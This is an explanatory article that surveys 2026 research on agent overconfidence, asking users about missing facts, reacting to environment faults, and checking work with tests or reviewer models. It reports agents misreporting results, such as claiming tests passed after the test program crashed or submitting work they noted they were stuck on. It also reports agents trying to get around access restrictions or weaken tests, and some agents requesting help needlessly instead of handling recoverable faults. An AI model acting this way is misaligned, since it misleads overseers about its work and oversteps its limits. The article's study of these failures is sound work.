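Overconfidence persists on harder tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, on two sets of command-line tasks. The model completed 73 and 62 percent of them and overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated its own by 38 and 41 points. On one task, both models predicted an 88 percent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

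Confidence estimates can improve when they draw on something other than the agent's own impression. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), stated confidence had an average discrimination of 72 percent on tasks involving everyday apps, compared with 86 percent for a method that looked up the outcomes of similar past tasks. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) reported 57 percent for a coding agent's stated confidence and 77 percent for a score that a small second model calculated from the agent's output. In two comparisons, stopping runs with bad scores reduced computing by 14 and 19 percent, but it also lowered the share of completed tasks by 5 and 1 percentage points, respectively, because some stopped runs would have succeeded.

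Training can also help agents predict failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models for confidence that matched the eventual result. They learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at a task would fail. This could help an agent pass a hard task to a human at the start, but would help less in catching a bad attempt at a task the agent can usually do. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that in long research tasks, where agents often abandon one line of search for another, only confidence near the end was useful. This favours making a second attempt over interrupting the agent halfway.

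### Questions about missing information

An agent may be able to do a task and still lack a fact that only the user has. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five such facts in each of 300 tasks. For example, a database question asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could question a simulated human, a language model that supplied a fact only when asked about it. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started to explore the files or database.

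In the table, a task counts as completed if at least one of three runs succeeded.

| | Completed with all facts | Completed when the agent had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% |
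| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The models used to check the tasks completed no more than 5 percent of them when they had no one to ask, so answers helped a great deal when the agents obtained them. But the agents missed most of the gaps in the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues think that models fill such gaps with common programming practice. Detecting a gap was not always enough either, since in 45 percent of one class of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

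The agents look worse when judged by completion rates than by the share of gaps they ask about, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. If a task has four gaps and an agent has a 60 percent chance of asking about each, it will ask about all four in 13 percent of attempts. If the chance is 90 percent, it will do so in 66 percent.

Newer models do much better. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 77 percent of the tasks and Muse Wonder 1.0 completed 80 percent, according to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38 percent in the same ranking, higher than in the paper, so the two sources aren't fully comparable. Still, the large improvement within the ranking suggests that poor questioning in early 2026 was not a fixed limit of language models. Trinh and colleagues had already improved a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions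 and penalising irrelevant ones, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks.

Completed tasks don't show how many needless questions an agent asked. In the April experiments, only 26 to 57 percent of questions concerned a real gap. A real person, unlike a simulated one, may lose patience and stop reading. According to *CONTRA* (2026), agents left to decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, while a method that generates several programs and asks wherever they behave differently raises many unnecessary ones. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance often levelled off or declined as the number of questions grew. Users may also not know the answer.

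The opposite error, proceeding without asking, is harder for a user to notice. *ClarEval* (2026) reports that when an instruction is ambiguous and the agent has one chance to respond, its most common failure is to pick a likely meaning and write code for it. Asked to "clean up" a table, for instance, an agent may write a program that runs without an error but deletes every row with a missing value.

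### Error messages that agents don't act on

Sometimes the agent's surroundings do show that it needs help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, put faults into the environments of 102 otherwise solvable programming tasks. The agent could get past some faults, such as files it had no permission to change, only with outside help. Others disappeared if the agent tried again. For each lasting fault, the researchers defined which error messages and checks were enough to establish it, and a program marked the step at which the agent had seen them.

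When a fault required outside help, eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had seen enough to tell after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made about 39 more tool calls on average, although they could have ended the task and reported that the work was unverified. Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with a tool for requesting human help and instructions on when to use it.

| After sufficient evidence | Without the help tool | With the help tool |
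|---|---|---|
| Further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that used up all 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.9% | 0.7% |

Unsafe requests included attempts to get around access restrictions or weaken the tests. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected in these runs came after the agent had seen enough evidence to stop. Agents saw that evidence equally early with and without the help tool, so the tool changed how they responded to the fault but not how quickly they found it.

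The tool also led to a few false alarms. In ten runs, an agent asked for help and submitted no work, even though the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70 to 64 percent.

Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, so Chen and colleagues added a monitor outside the model. When error messages matched a known pattern, it inserted a partly completed request for help and a reminder to review what was still possible. On 102 new tasks, the rate of accepted requests under lasting faults rose from 16 to 43 percent. A script then repaired the environment, and the share of tasks completed rose from 8 to 22 percent. On tasks without a fault, the success rate hardly changed. The monitor only had to recognise known error patterns, so these gains may not extend to unanticipated faults.

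Nearly all the requests included the fault and the help needed, but 36 percent left out part of what the agent had already done or checked. A person who takes over after such a request may have to repeat that work.

### Tests as a trigger

Many mistakes produce no error message until someone runs a test. Anthropic's *Best practices* advises users to give Claude Code a check it can run, because otherwise the agent stops when the work looks done and the user has to find every mistake. An agent whose test fails has a reason to keep working, and to ask for help if the test keeps failing.

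An agent can design its own test when nobody has supplied one. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared plain agents with agents that designed their own checks. On a hard set of tasks involving everyday apps, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 65 to 78 percent with the checks, and on an easier set Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 71 to 92 percent. On airline customer service tasks, GPT-5.5 gained only 2 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run.

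A separate experiment measured the checks against the true results and let agents retry when a check failed.

| Tasks | Wrong work that passed | Right work that failed | Gain from retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom customer service | 13% | 23% | 4.6 points |
| Everyday apps | 29% | 23% | 1.5 points |
| Airline customer service | 39% | 26% | 1.5 points |
| Retail customer service | 53% | 25% | 1.0 point |

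The gain was largest where the checks missed the fewest wrong results. Even those checks would be a mediocre basis for deciding when to interrupt a person. If an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right, the telecom checks would flag about 17 of the 20 wrong results and 18 of the 80 right ones, so about half the interruptions would be needless. The retail checks would flag 9 wrong results and 20 right ones. A needless retry uses some computing but doesn't interrupt anyone, so it makes sense for the agent to try again first and ask a person only if the check keeps failing.

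Tests written by people usually make fewer such errors, but they also cover only the behaviour that their authors considered. A test is also no use if the agent misreports the result. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) studied what six models reported after a tool had failed, for example whether they wrote that the tests had passed when the testing program had crashed. The models made far fewer false claims of success when they reported in a structured format. Software that reads the result directly would avoid the problem.

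### A second model's review

A second model can review work that has no test. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each command-line task 32 times, then had different models pick the attempt most likely to be correct.

| Who selected the attempt | Success on the easier set | Success on the harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B itself | 54% | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65% | 44% |
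| Perfect choice | 85% | 56% |

With the stronger reviewer, Qwen scored 8 to 10 percentage points higher than when it reviewed itself, but the reviewer still missed many of the correct attempts. Choosing the best of 32 attempts is also easier than deciding whether a single attempt is good enough to accept. On one task, Qwen rated 31 of its own attempts as successful when only one was.

A reviewer's confidence also depends on its instructions. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs, the share of failed tasks that received a confidence of at least 70 percent fell from 72 to 45 percent. One reviewer had given a small change 85 percent because it matched the surrounding code. The reviewer looking for bugs gave the same change 25 percent after finding that another part of the program would discard the new data. Looking for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.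 For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, it lowered confidence about equally on good and bad work, so subtracting a fixed amount from the original estimates would have worked about as well.

Reviewers can share the errors of the agent they review, even when the reviewers and the agent were built by different companies. Before the tasks began, the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study agreed on whether an attempt would succeed in 87 percent of cases, and only 13 percent of those agreements were correct. Nearly all the estimates were optimistic, so asking a human only when the models disagreed would have missed most failures. After the search for bugs, the models agreed in 44 percent of cases, and 38 percent of those agreements were correct.

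*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports better results for a reviewer that scores code against written criteria without running it. Given a correct and an incorrect solution to the same task, the reviewer scored the correct one higher 83 percent of the time. The rate was 87 percent when the correct solution resembled the project's own and 76 percent when it was written differently. The reviewer therefore seems to partly reward familiar-looking code, which would make it less reliable when a correct solution is unusual or a conventional one is wrong.

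### Intentions that no test contains

Tests and reviewers can't supply a fact that only the user knows. Suppose an agent is asked to count quick pit stops and assumes that "quick" means under 25 seconds. It can write a test with a stop of 24 seconds and one of 26, and its program will pass. A second model may approve the result because 25 seconds is a reasonable guess. If the user meant under 22 seconds, the count is wrong, and no error message will appear.

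In HiL-Bench, the final tests detected such mistakes only because the test writers knew the missing facts. A user who could write an equally complete test would already have stated the threshold. For this kind of gap, the agent has to notice that it made a choice for the user. A rule could help by requiring the agent, before submitting the work, to list every value it assumed. The user could then quickly correct "under 25 seconds", but the list would omit any assumption the agent didn't recognise as one.
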